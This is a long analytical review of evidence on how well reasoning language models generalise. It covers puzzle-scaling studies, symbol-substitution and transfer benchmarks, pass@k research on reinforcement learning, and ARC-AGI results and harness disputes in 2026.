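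*OMEGA* (2025) examines the same question in mathematics. It distinguishes exploratory, compositional (combining skills) and transformative generalisation. According to Zhao and colleagues, it found that models fail to integrate or adapt learned skills on novel or creative problems. Such problems are closer to real use than shifting letters, but the result dates from June 2025, and models have improved greatly at mathematics since then.

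### Longer problems

Even in the letter puzzles, models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters so that the result had four.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger models on four puzzles that can be lengthened without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. N discs take at least 2^N − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

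"The Illusion of Thinking" tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size, usually 25 times at each size. It also compared the reasoning versions of Claude and DeepSeek with their non-reasoning versions. On easy puzzles the non-reasoning versions did as well or better, while writing less. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started writing less, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method, so that they only had to carry it out, made no real difference.

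Accuracy can fall steeply as puzzles get longer even if a model's skill at choosing each move stays the same, because small errors add up. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the attempt, it will solve 73% of five-disc puzzles, 28% of seven-disc puzzles, 8% of eight-disc puzzles and almost no ten-disc puzzles.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) attributed the collapse mainly to the design of the tests. At about ten tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes some 41,000 tokens for twelve discs and 82,000 for thirteen, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the researchers had marked models down for failing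 to solve an impossible puzzle. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, and they nearly always succeeded.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and, in a revised version, dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before they reached the token limit, and that the programming test had too few trials for firm statistics. The revised paper adds a test in which DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most probable next token. The model still collapsed, one disc earlier in the case of the Tower of Hanoi. Random token choices were therefore not the main cause, though a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

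The River Crossing result holds up best against the criticism. With three pairs, the puzzle takes only eleven moves, yet most of the models failed at it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare online. If they are right, familiarity with a puzzle mattered more than its length, and this result supports the sceptics' case better than the paper's more famous one does.

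The two sides also disagree about whether writing a program should count as solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues exclude it because the standard solution is probably in the training data, so a model could recall it without working anything out. This is a fair rule for a test of reasoning, but it matters less for a forecast about work, because a person who needed the 32,767 moves for fifteen discs would write a program too.

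Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing tasks that are difficult but short. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, argue that very long puzzles mostly test bookkeeping. In their benchmark, ProofGrid, models write, check and repair logical proofs of a few pages at most. A program checks every step, so a model can't get credit for a right answer reached through faulty reasoning.

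### Unfamiliar symbols and rules

Changing the symbols in a problem is a useful test because it leaves the logic intact. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 14 models, including several from late 2025. Each task gives the model a few example inputs with their outputs, and the model must work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

One rule rearranges a list by multiplying each item's position, counted from 0, by a fixed number and wrapping around at the end. The multiplier is the smallest number above 1 that shares no factor with the length of the list. In a list of eight, the multiplier is 3, so the item at position 2 moves to position 6 and the item at position 3 moves to position 1.

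The researchers then replaced the symbols consistently, for example by writing "a" wherever the original had "0". GPT-5's accuracy on these tasks fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, so it lost more than two-fifths of its correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 39.3% to 34.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's barely changed, from 34.2% to 32.5%. Reasoning models therefore need not depend heavily on familiar symbols.

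Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on all 1,054 tasks, at only 40.9%. On a subset of the tasks, the best model scored 39.8% and people scored 68.5%.

This gap may partly reflect ambiguity in the test, since several rules can fit the same examples, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Language models wrote each rule as a computer program, along with a second program that had to undo the first. This check ensures that each rule gives one output for each input, but not that the examples fit only one rule. If all the examples in the rearranging task were lists of eight, "always multiply by 3" would fit them as well as the true rule. On a list of seven, the true rule multiplies by 2, so a solver who had chosen the simpler rule would score zero. People may have guessed the intended rule more often because they share the test-makers' sense of what is natural, which is a real ability but a narrower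 one than abstract reasoning.

Some of the scores are also hard to believe. GPT-5.2 scored 28.3%, while the older GPT-5 scored 39.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored less than half as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-8B got every task wrong. Problems with answer formats or settings could produce results like these, so small differences between models on this benchmark mean little.

Ma and colleagues also compared their original tasks, or seeds, with up to nine variations on each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8% on the seeds and 41.0% on the variations. Although the score didn't fall when the inputs changed, this doesn't show transfer from practised problems to unfamiliar ones, because the researchers had newly generated the seeds too and there is no reason to think the model had practised them. Some variations also gave stronger clues to the rule, and on one set accuracy rose to 54.8%, nearly three times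 the baseline.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. It evaluated more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, all strong at mathematics, on scientific questions, programming, planning and logic, as well as on conversation and instruction-following, which don't require much reasoning. The gains carried over in only some of the models. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a high mathematics score alone whether a model has improved at other tasks.

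Models with similar scores on familiar problems can differ widely on unfamiliar ones. On MATH 500, a well-known set of competition problems, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 87.6% and 91.5%. In ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou had the same models write basic proofs in an unfamiliar logical notation, and they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively. The proofs use no mathematical facts, so a model can't rely on what it remembers about numbers or geometry. Gemini's score is strong evidence that it could apply its skill in a new setting, while the other two had apparently learned something narrower.

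OpenAI's o4-mini slightly beat the larger o3 on the 2025 AIME, but it scored 6% against o3's 22% on a harder proof-writing task. On the benchmark as a whole, o4-mini usually ranked in the bottom half of the 24 models. This supports the sceptics' warning about choosing models by their competition scores.

Transfer can also run in the other direction. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Another language model marked each answer against weighted criteria. For instance, if the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets only the first earns half marks. Unlike pass-or-fail rewards, partial credit lets the algorithm learn from a group of attempts even if none is fully correct.

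The trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved on four benchmarks that the researchers had not used to make the training questions: two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. This is useful evidence that training without a strict answer check can help in a field where such checks exist. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, with much more room to improve than leading models, and GPQA is close in subject to the training documents. The researchers also expected the model to learn habits, such as justifying each step, more than new knowledge, so the gains might not continue once a model has those habits.

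*GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) is the best test among these experiments of how broadly current models can reason. It has 365 original problems and 1,095 variants, all needing only school-level knowledge. Many are puzzles about seating plans, hidden clues or the best use of limited resources. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 26 models tested, with 62.8%, although leading models get nearly full marks on many mathematics and physics tests.

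Liu and colleagues conclude that models' reasoning depends heavily on the subject. The score alone is weak evidence for this, because they removed problems that top models solved easily. If a model could solve 850 of 1,000 everyday puzzles and the test-makers discarded 600 of the ones it solved, its score would fall from 85% to 62.5% (250 of the remaining 400), even though its ability at everyday reasoning had not changed.

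Selection is a smaller problem when comparing two versions of a model on the same puzzles. General365 includes ordinary and reasoning versions of two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Type of problem | DeepSeek, ordinary | DeepSeek, reasoning | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex constraints | 40.7 | 57.1 | 52.0 | 59.4 |
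| Many cases to enumerate | 46.9 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| Space and time | 26.1 | 45.1 | 33.2 | 51.4 |
| Trial and backtracking | 50.3 | 64.9 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| Misleading or counter-intuitive rules | 37.1 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| Hidden information | 29.6 | 52.3 | 48.1 | 60.0 |
| Best strategy | 22.5 | 48.3 | 40.8 | 48.3 |
| Probability | 35.2 | 53.4 | 47.7 | 53.4 |
| Overall | 37.6 | 54.9 | 48.5 | 57.2 |

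Reasoning helped in 15 of the 16 comparisons, often by a lot. Such broad gains on seating plans and spatial puzzles would be surprising if companies had only taught their models to pass mathematics and programming tests. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of working longer, but people who use a reasoning model get both.

Both models' scores changed least on problems with misleading or counter-intuitive rules, where Qwen did slightly worse. These problems require a model to follow the stated rules instead of what usually works. A difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance, but the pattern fits the view that reasoning training helps least when a problem conflicts with past experience.

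Even this test is fairly close to the training. About two-thirds of the original problems have a numerical answer, and all have a definite solution that the test-makers could write down. The results are good evidence of transfer to other kinds of puzzle, but not to work where people disagree about what a good answer is.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or only elicit them?

Reinforcement learning might have given the models their breadth by teaching the base model, the network that pretraining produces, new ways to reason. Or it might only have made the base model more likely to use ways of reasoning it already had. In the second case, the base model would limit what further reasoning training could achieve.

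Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures. If two of ten attempts succeed, there are 56 ways to choose three failures and 120 ways to choose any three attempts, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

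*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

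Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, average success rises from 11% to 40%. But if one success in several attempts is enough, the base model does better with nine or more attempts. With 100 attempts it averages 93%, while the trained model can't exceed 50%. Training has made the model much more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

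The training method makes such narrowing plausible. A model learns nothing from problems it always fails, so training makes the approaches that already work more likely, which necessarily makes others less likely. Yue and colleagues found that during training, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They also found that base models already assigned a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

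Lucky guesses can't explain most of the result, although a model with hundreds of attempts might hit on the right number by accident. The researchers checked this by reading the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. On the much harder 2024 AIME, it had valid working for five of the six problems the researchers could judge.

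A better objection is that the training was too short and narrow to reveal what the method can do. The main mathematics models were trained on only two sets of problems. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 paper, reports new abilities after longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its full title that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model. A curriculum, which usually means practice in order of difficulty, might help because a model that has mastered an easier problem may occasionally solve the next one, giving the algorithm a success to reinforce. Yue and colleagues describe the limit they found as one of current methods, and suggest longer training and interaction with an environment as ways past it.

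The puzzles from Shojaee and colleagues provide some independent evidence. With equal token budgets, ordinary and reasoning versions had similar pass@k scores on MATH 500, but the reasoning versions kept a clear advantage on medium-sized puzzles. The crossover in mathematics may therefore depend partly on using familiar problems, which a base model can solve if it tries often enough. The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of training, because one of the two pairs is the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking switched on and off.

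It is also hard to say when an ability is new. If a base model fails 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts, so they limit themselves to numbers of attempts that a researcher could run, which is reasonable for short problems.

For long tasks, it matters little in practice whether training creates an ability or elicits one the base model already had. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 56 million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it will complete the task 60% of the time. Even if the base model could already do every step, it was too unreliable to use for the whole task.

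For the same reason, a ceiling of the kind Yue and colleagues describe would not by itself rule out AGI in 2027. Developers can also raise the ceiling by improving the base model or by training it on a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that the second method, distillation, adds new ways of reasoning. But it can't explain how the strongest model would surpass all existing ones, which the forecasts for 2027 also require. Models' recent solutions to open mathematical problems are suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows how often the base models would have found them.

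### Which failures have shrunk

General365 offers the clearest comparison between generations, since Liu and colleagues gave older and newer models the same problems. OpenAI's scores rose from 44.4% for o3-mini to 51.0% for o4-mini and 58.6% for GPT-5, though GPT-5.1 did no better. Google's rose from 48.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. If scores follow the usual S-shaped curve, an equal step along it would take Google's next model to about 75%.

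Scores for choosing the best strategy also rose, from 34.2% to 50.8% between the two Gemini models, but this remained the weakest category for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On problems with misleading rules, Gemini gained 7.6 points, about half its overall gain, whereas OpenAI's models gained 18.6 points between o3-mini and GPT-5, more than their overall gain. Weakness on misleading rules therefore seems to depend on how a company trains its models, as sensitivity to new symbols does.

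Results on logical proofs are similarly mixed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report very rapid progress since late 2024 and strong results on several basic tasks, but no model could solve the hardest problems. Even the best models often wrote a proof containing a mistaken step, then correctly rejected the same step when it was presented on its own. This matters for long projects, where a model has to find its own errors without someone pointing to the faulty line.

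None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of autumn 2026. Astra's progress on the ARC Prize puzzles is a reason to expect higher scores, but it doesn't show what those scores would be. The evidence about short River Crossing puzzles is even older and comes from models that were current in early 2025.

The finding that base models catch up is the hardest to update, because researchers need access to a model both before and after reinforcement learning. They can get this for many open-weight models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions of their leading models. Only those companies can repeat the experiment on the systems that matter most to a 2027 forecast.

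## What the ARC-AGI tests show about learning new tasks

ARC Prize has built three tests from tasks that ought to be new to every model. Sceptics relied on these tests more than on any others, because ordinary people could do the tasks without preparation while the best models failed. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving "true generalization" and that his tests measured the abilities that models lacked.

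Models have since scored close to full marks on all three tests, and they took only about six months to do so on the newest. Either models have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, or developers have become much quicker at preparing them for each new test.

### Two generations of coloured grids

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees two to six pairs of small coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a research note from the IT company Cognizant, describes one rule that removes everything except the largest shape and another that moves objects as if gravity were pulling on them. The rule changes with every task, so the solver can't reuse the last answer.

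Chollet published the test in 2019, and language models made almost no progress on it for five years, going from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, so ARC Prize tested it on 100 unpublished tasks to check whether it had merely fitted the public ones, according to the foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

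*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the test as a new challenge for reasoning models. It kept the grids but made the rules more complex. For example, a task might include a small key that pairs shapes with colours, and the solver would have to notice that the key explains the rest of the grid. o3 scored only about 3% on the new version.

Scores rose steadily over the next year. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 public contest, which has strict computing limits, and that the best scored 24%. Commercial models had no such limits. According to ARC Prize, at the end of 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and a system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 a task. Many of the year's best systems used a "refinement loop", in which the system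 writes a candidate solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring over 90% on both grid tests.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, along with contests worth $2 million. It replaces the grid puzzles with 135 simple, turn-based video games, 25 of them public. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC-AGI-3* that the player has to explore each game and infer its goal. The player has to act to get any information, whereas the grid puzzles gave all of it at the start.

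In one game, cd82, the player has a container and sees a picture in the top left corner. One button rotates the container and another pours paint. To win, the player must line up the container and use the paint to reproduce the picture, but nobody explains the buttons or the goal.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for one level:

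score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

Suppose a person needs 10 actions to finish a level. The model's score is then:

| Actions the model uses | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 40 | 6.25% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 10 or fewer | 100% |

Halving the number of actions quadruples the score, until the model matches the person. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that a model can't score well by trying everything. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game. To save money, ARC Prize also planned to stop a model once it had taken five times as many actions as the person. With that limit, the model that needs 100 actions would never finish, and the lowest score for a completed level would be 4%.

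The human baseline has had two definitions. At launch, it was set by the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median among players who finished the level, which is easier to match. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15, a model that uses 30 scores 11% by the first definition and 25% by the second. Switching baselines could therefore roughly double a low score, but it couldn't explain an increase from 0.4% to 62.7%.

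ARC Prize also says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical player would score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 participants. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of such games that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the scoring formula makes it believable, since a player who takes 1.4 times as many actions as the baseline loses half the marks. Alberto's popular essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* probably overstates human performance in saying that people reliably score above 90%.

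### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The best scores then rose as follows:

| When (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
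| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 1.26 times as many actions as a person, or by playing about 63% of the levels (by weight) as well as a person and failing the rest. ARC Prize's observations favour the second explanation. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved. The rise in scores therefore came mainly from models understanding more of the games, and less from the squaring in the formula.

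With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Chollet had objected to earlier high scores because models needed far more experience than people to acquire a skill. Astra needed less experience than people within a single game, which makes this the most important result for the argument about general intelligence.

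Astra was still expensive. Its best run cost $18,817, or at least $171 a game, since it could have covered at most the 110 unpublished games out of 135. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### What the model remembers between moves

Astra's two September scores come from the same model, run with two setups that retain different information between requests. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning. When the conversation gets long, it replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

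OpenAI had argued for these two settings on 29 July, before Astra's release. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too.

When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, which it also uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI found that Sol spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

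Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness that was made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that companies would then compete under different conditions, but he thought this was acceptable as long as everyone reported the settings and the cost.

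ARC Prize's own results for Astra show how much memory matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to reason in the visible text, which the harness can keep. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made little difference. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it ran about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter as with the Standard harness and used half as many tokens.

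### Which score counts?

The most widely shared comparison at Astra's launch was its 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that TNW had itself repeated the comparison without saying so. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. A commenter in kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* reports that readers found a note on OpenAI's scorecard estimating that Sol would score about 30% on the other harness, where Astra scored 99.9%. Astra's gain is large on either harness, but the mixed comparison combines the effect of the better model with the effect of the other harness's better memory.

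TNW also reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave 98.6% and the published post a higher figure. Two Stanford researchers criticise the wider practice of re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. On this test, the choice of which result to report makes little difference, because all six of Astra's results with the Provider Adapter lie between 96.7% and 99.9%.

Some critics treat 62.7% as the only real score. Live Science describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use, but TNW says that any developer can use the features it relies on. Both can be right, because any customer can switch these features on for OpenAI's models, but nobody can use them with Claude or Gemini. The Standard harness is therefore better for ranking companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using the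 Standard harness.

However, the 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. Retaining its reasoning gives the model no outside information about the games, and the human testers kept their memories too. The lower score reflects a different ability, deciding what to write down before the rest is lost. A model would need that ability on a job that lasts for months and produces more material than fits in its context.

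A harness can also supply the strategy for a task. In an experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness hand-built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder takes this as evidence that the model could see the game and press the buttons, and that the hand-built strategy didn't transfer. Two games are a small sample, but the drop is hard to explain in any other way.

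Later harnesses are more general, and their results are harder to dismiss. TNW reports that with one from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a harness that its makers claim scores 99.95%, also with Opus 5. It runs a loop that isn't specific to any one game. The agent writes its next moves to a file, and a program carries them out and logs what happened, including the mistakes. The agent then reads the log before planning again.

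If these results hold up, a model released in July could already learn nearly all the games with a good external memory. Astra's advance over Opus 5 would be smaller than it appears from the rise in score from 30.2% to 99.9%, and better software around the models would account for part of the progress since March. But the Strands figure is self-reported, and ARC Prize warns against treating such community results as evidence of progress towards AGI.

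### How the models' play changed

In the spring, the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why both scored under 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the results. Most often, the models identified what individual actions did but never combined these observations into an understanding of the game. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one button rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it should line up the container and then use the paint to copy the picture.

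The models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 suggested that a game about combinations of keys might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The models identified other games as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Because of these loose resemblances, they wasted moves on the wrong rules. These errors are what one would expect of a system that relies on familiar patterns, and they were some of the best evidence the sceptics had.

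Winning a level could reinforce a model's misunderstanding of the rules. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click would teleport its character. The game was about pushing and matching shapes, but the first level was simple enough to win anyway. Opus treated the win as proof of its theory and got stuck on the second level.

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, thought the two models compressed their observations differently. Opus settled on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 kept adding possibilities without choosing one.

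Astra's notes from September look very different. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact, algebra-like notation for each game to record where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves should come next. In one game, a single line listed, in order, the length to which it would set each of several coloured mechanisms. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs, and it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of the moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

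That last step addresses the error that had trapped Opus, because a player who tests predictions is less likely to keep a false theory after a lucky win. The notes may not reflect how the model chose its moves, since a model can write an explanation that plays no part in its decisions. But Astra also won the games in few moves, which would be very difficult without a roughly correct idea of the rules. The evidence now suggests that language models can form and test a theory of an unfamiliar game, at least for small games with fixed rules.

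### Could practice on similar games explain the jump?

ARC Prize keeps a set of the games hidden, which it says means nobody can memorise them. But a developer could still generate thousands of small games with the same sort of grid, the same buttons and no instructions, and use reinforcement learning to reward a model for winning in few moves. The model would learn useful habits, such as trying each button once and looking for a target picture. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice of this kind Astra had.

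There are reasons to doubt that high scores on the earlier tests show general intelligence. Cognizant's researchers trained a tiny model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC data. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one chip. With two guesses per task, the model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, close to o3's first result on the unpublished ones, but only about 17% of the tasks on ARC-AGI-2. Specialised practice can therefore produce a high score on the original test without general intelligence, though most of the benefit disappears when the puzzles get harder.

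In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules to explain the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. That is far below the leading models' scores, but it shows how much a designer can gain by building in the right assumptions about the puzzles.

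Astra's results on other tests are also uneven. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch's index put it clearly first, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis tied it with Sol at 61 points. On the company's more specific tests, Astra made up fewer facts than Sol but did worse at banking support and at reasoning over long texts. One might expect broader gains if Astra had become a far better learner in general. These results don't rule that out, because most of those tests measure what a model can already do rather than how quickly it learns something new.

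But practice can't explain the whole rise. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, without any further training, so Sol already had some ability that didn't show under the old harness. The improvement also began before Astra, as models from two competing companies had made large gains by July.

Games outside the test also provide a little evidence. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, in which Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after Sol's training data ended, but it is a sequel to a popular game discussed at length online, so the training data may have covered much of what Sol needed.

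Comparing scores on public and hidden games would help to separate practice from general skill. On the older harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. The public games may have become familiar, or they may simply be easier. Even if they had become familiar, a low score on the hidden games wouldn't show how much a model had practised on imitations of both.

The most useful evidence would be a model's score on a new kind of test, taken before anyone could prepare for it. The results so far support the sceptics. o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test but about 3% on the second, and models that had nearly mastered the second began below 1% on the third. Scores then rose faster on each new test than they had on the one before. A system that could learn any new task as a person does should start well above zero, and no leading model has yet done that on a new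 ARC test.

### What Chollet said before and after

Semafor reports that when ARC-AGI-3 launched, before scores rose, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress towards AGI. He had also written in February 2026 that he expected models to saturate the test in about a year, and that scores would rise fast if companies targeted it as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. That post is quoted in a Hacker News discussion in which intenex argues that Astra is effectively AGI.

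The first of these statements implies that the jump from under 1% to 62.7% is clearly progress towards AGI, but the second implies that a fast rise could partly reflect companies' efforts to do well on this particular test. Chollet's criterion would have been more useful if he had said in advance how to distinguish such efforts from progress towards AGI.

After Astra's release, he treated the result as real progress. Pixel Magazine reports that he called progress twice as fast as he had foreseen and moved his AGI forecast earlier. In February he had expected saturation to take about a year, and it took about six months, which fits his description. The change is notable because he is the best-known critic of benchmark scores and based it on a test he had designed.

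His colleagues also praised the result without calling Astra AGI. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Kamradt describes a meaningful step change in how well and how efficiently the model learns new environments. The foundation called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, said they did not yet have the evidence to call it AGI.

Astra now learns the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people do, but that doesn't establish that it is AGI. ARC Prize has said that AGI arrives when a system can learn like a human, and its definition covers any skill a human can acquire. The 135 small games are a narrow sample of those skills. Chollet argued in March that a true AGI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. His argument makes passing the test necessary for AGI, but not sufficient.

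The result weakens one reason for expecting AGI to arrive well after 2027. In March, almost anyone could solve these simple games and no model could, so it was reasonable for a sceptic to guess that a solution might take years, but it came much sooner. Yet the games end within a session and their rules never change, so success at them is poor evidence that a model could spend six months learning a profession.

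### The next test

At the end of October, EconoTimes was still reporting Astra's two September scores. It noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work. OpenAI defines AGI by such work, so the puzzle scores don't show whether Astra meets that standard.

ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best models when they use one particular harness. ARC Prize now labels each result on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* with the harness used, and models using the Standard harness can still improve. The foundation says it is exploring how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Case and Danger call the successor ARC-AGI-4 and describe it as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would be much harder to score, because counting a player's moves only works if the game has a definite end.

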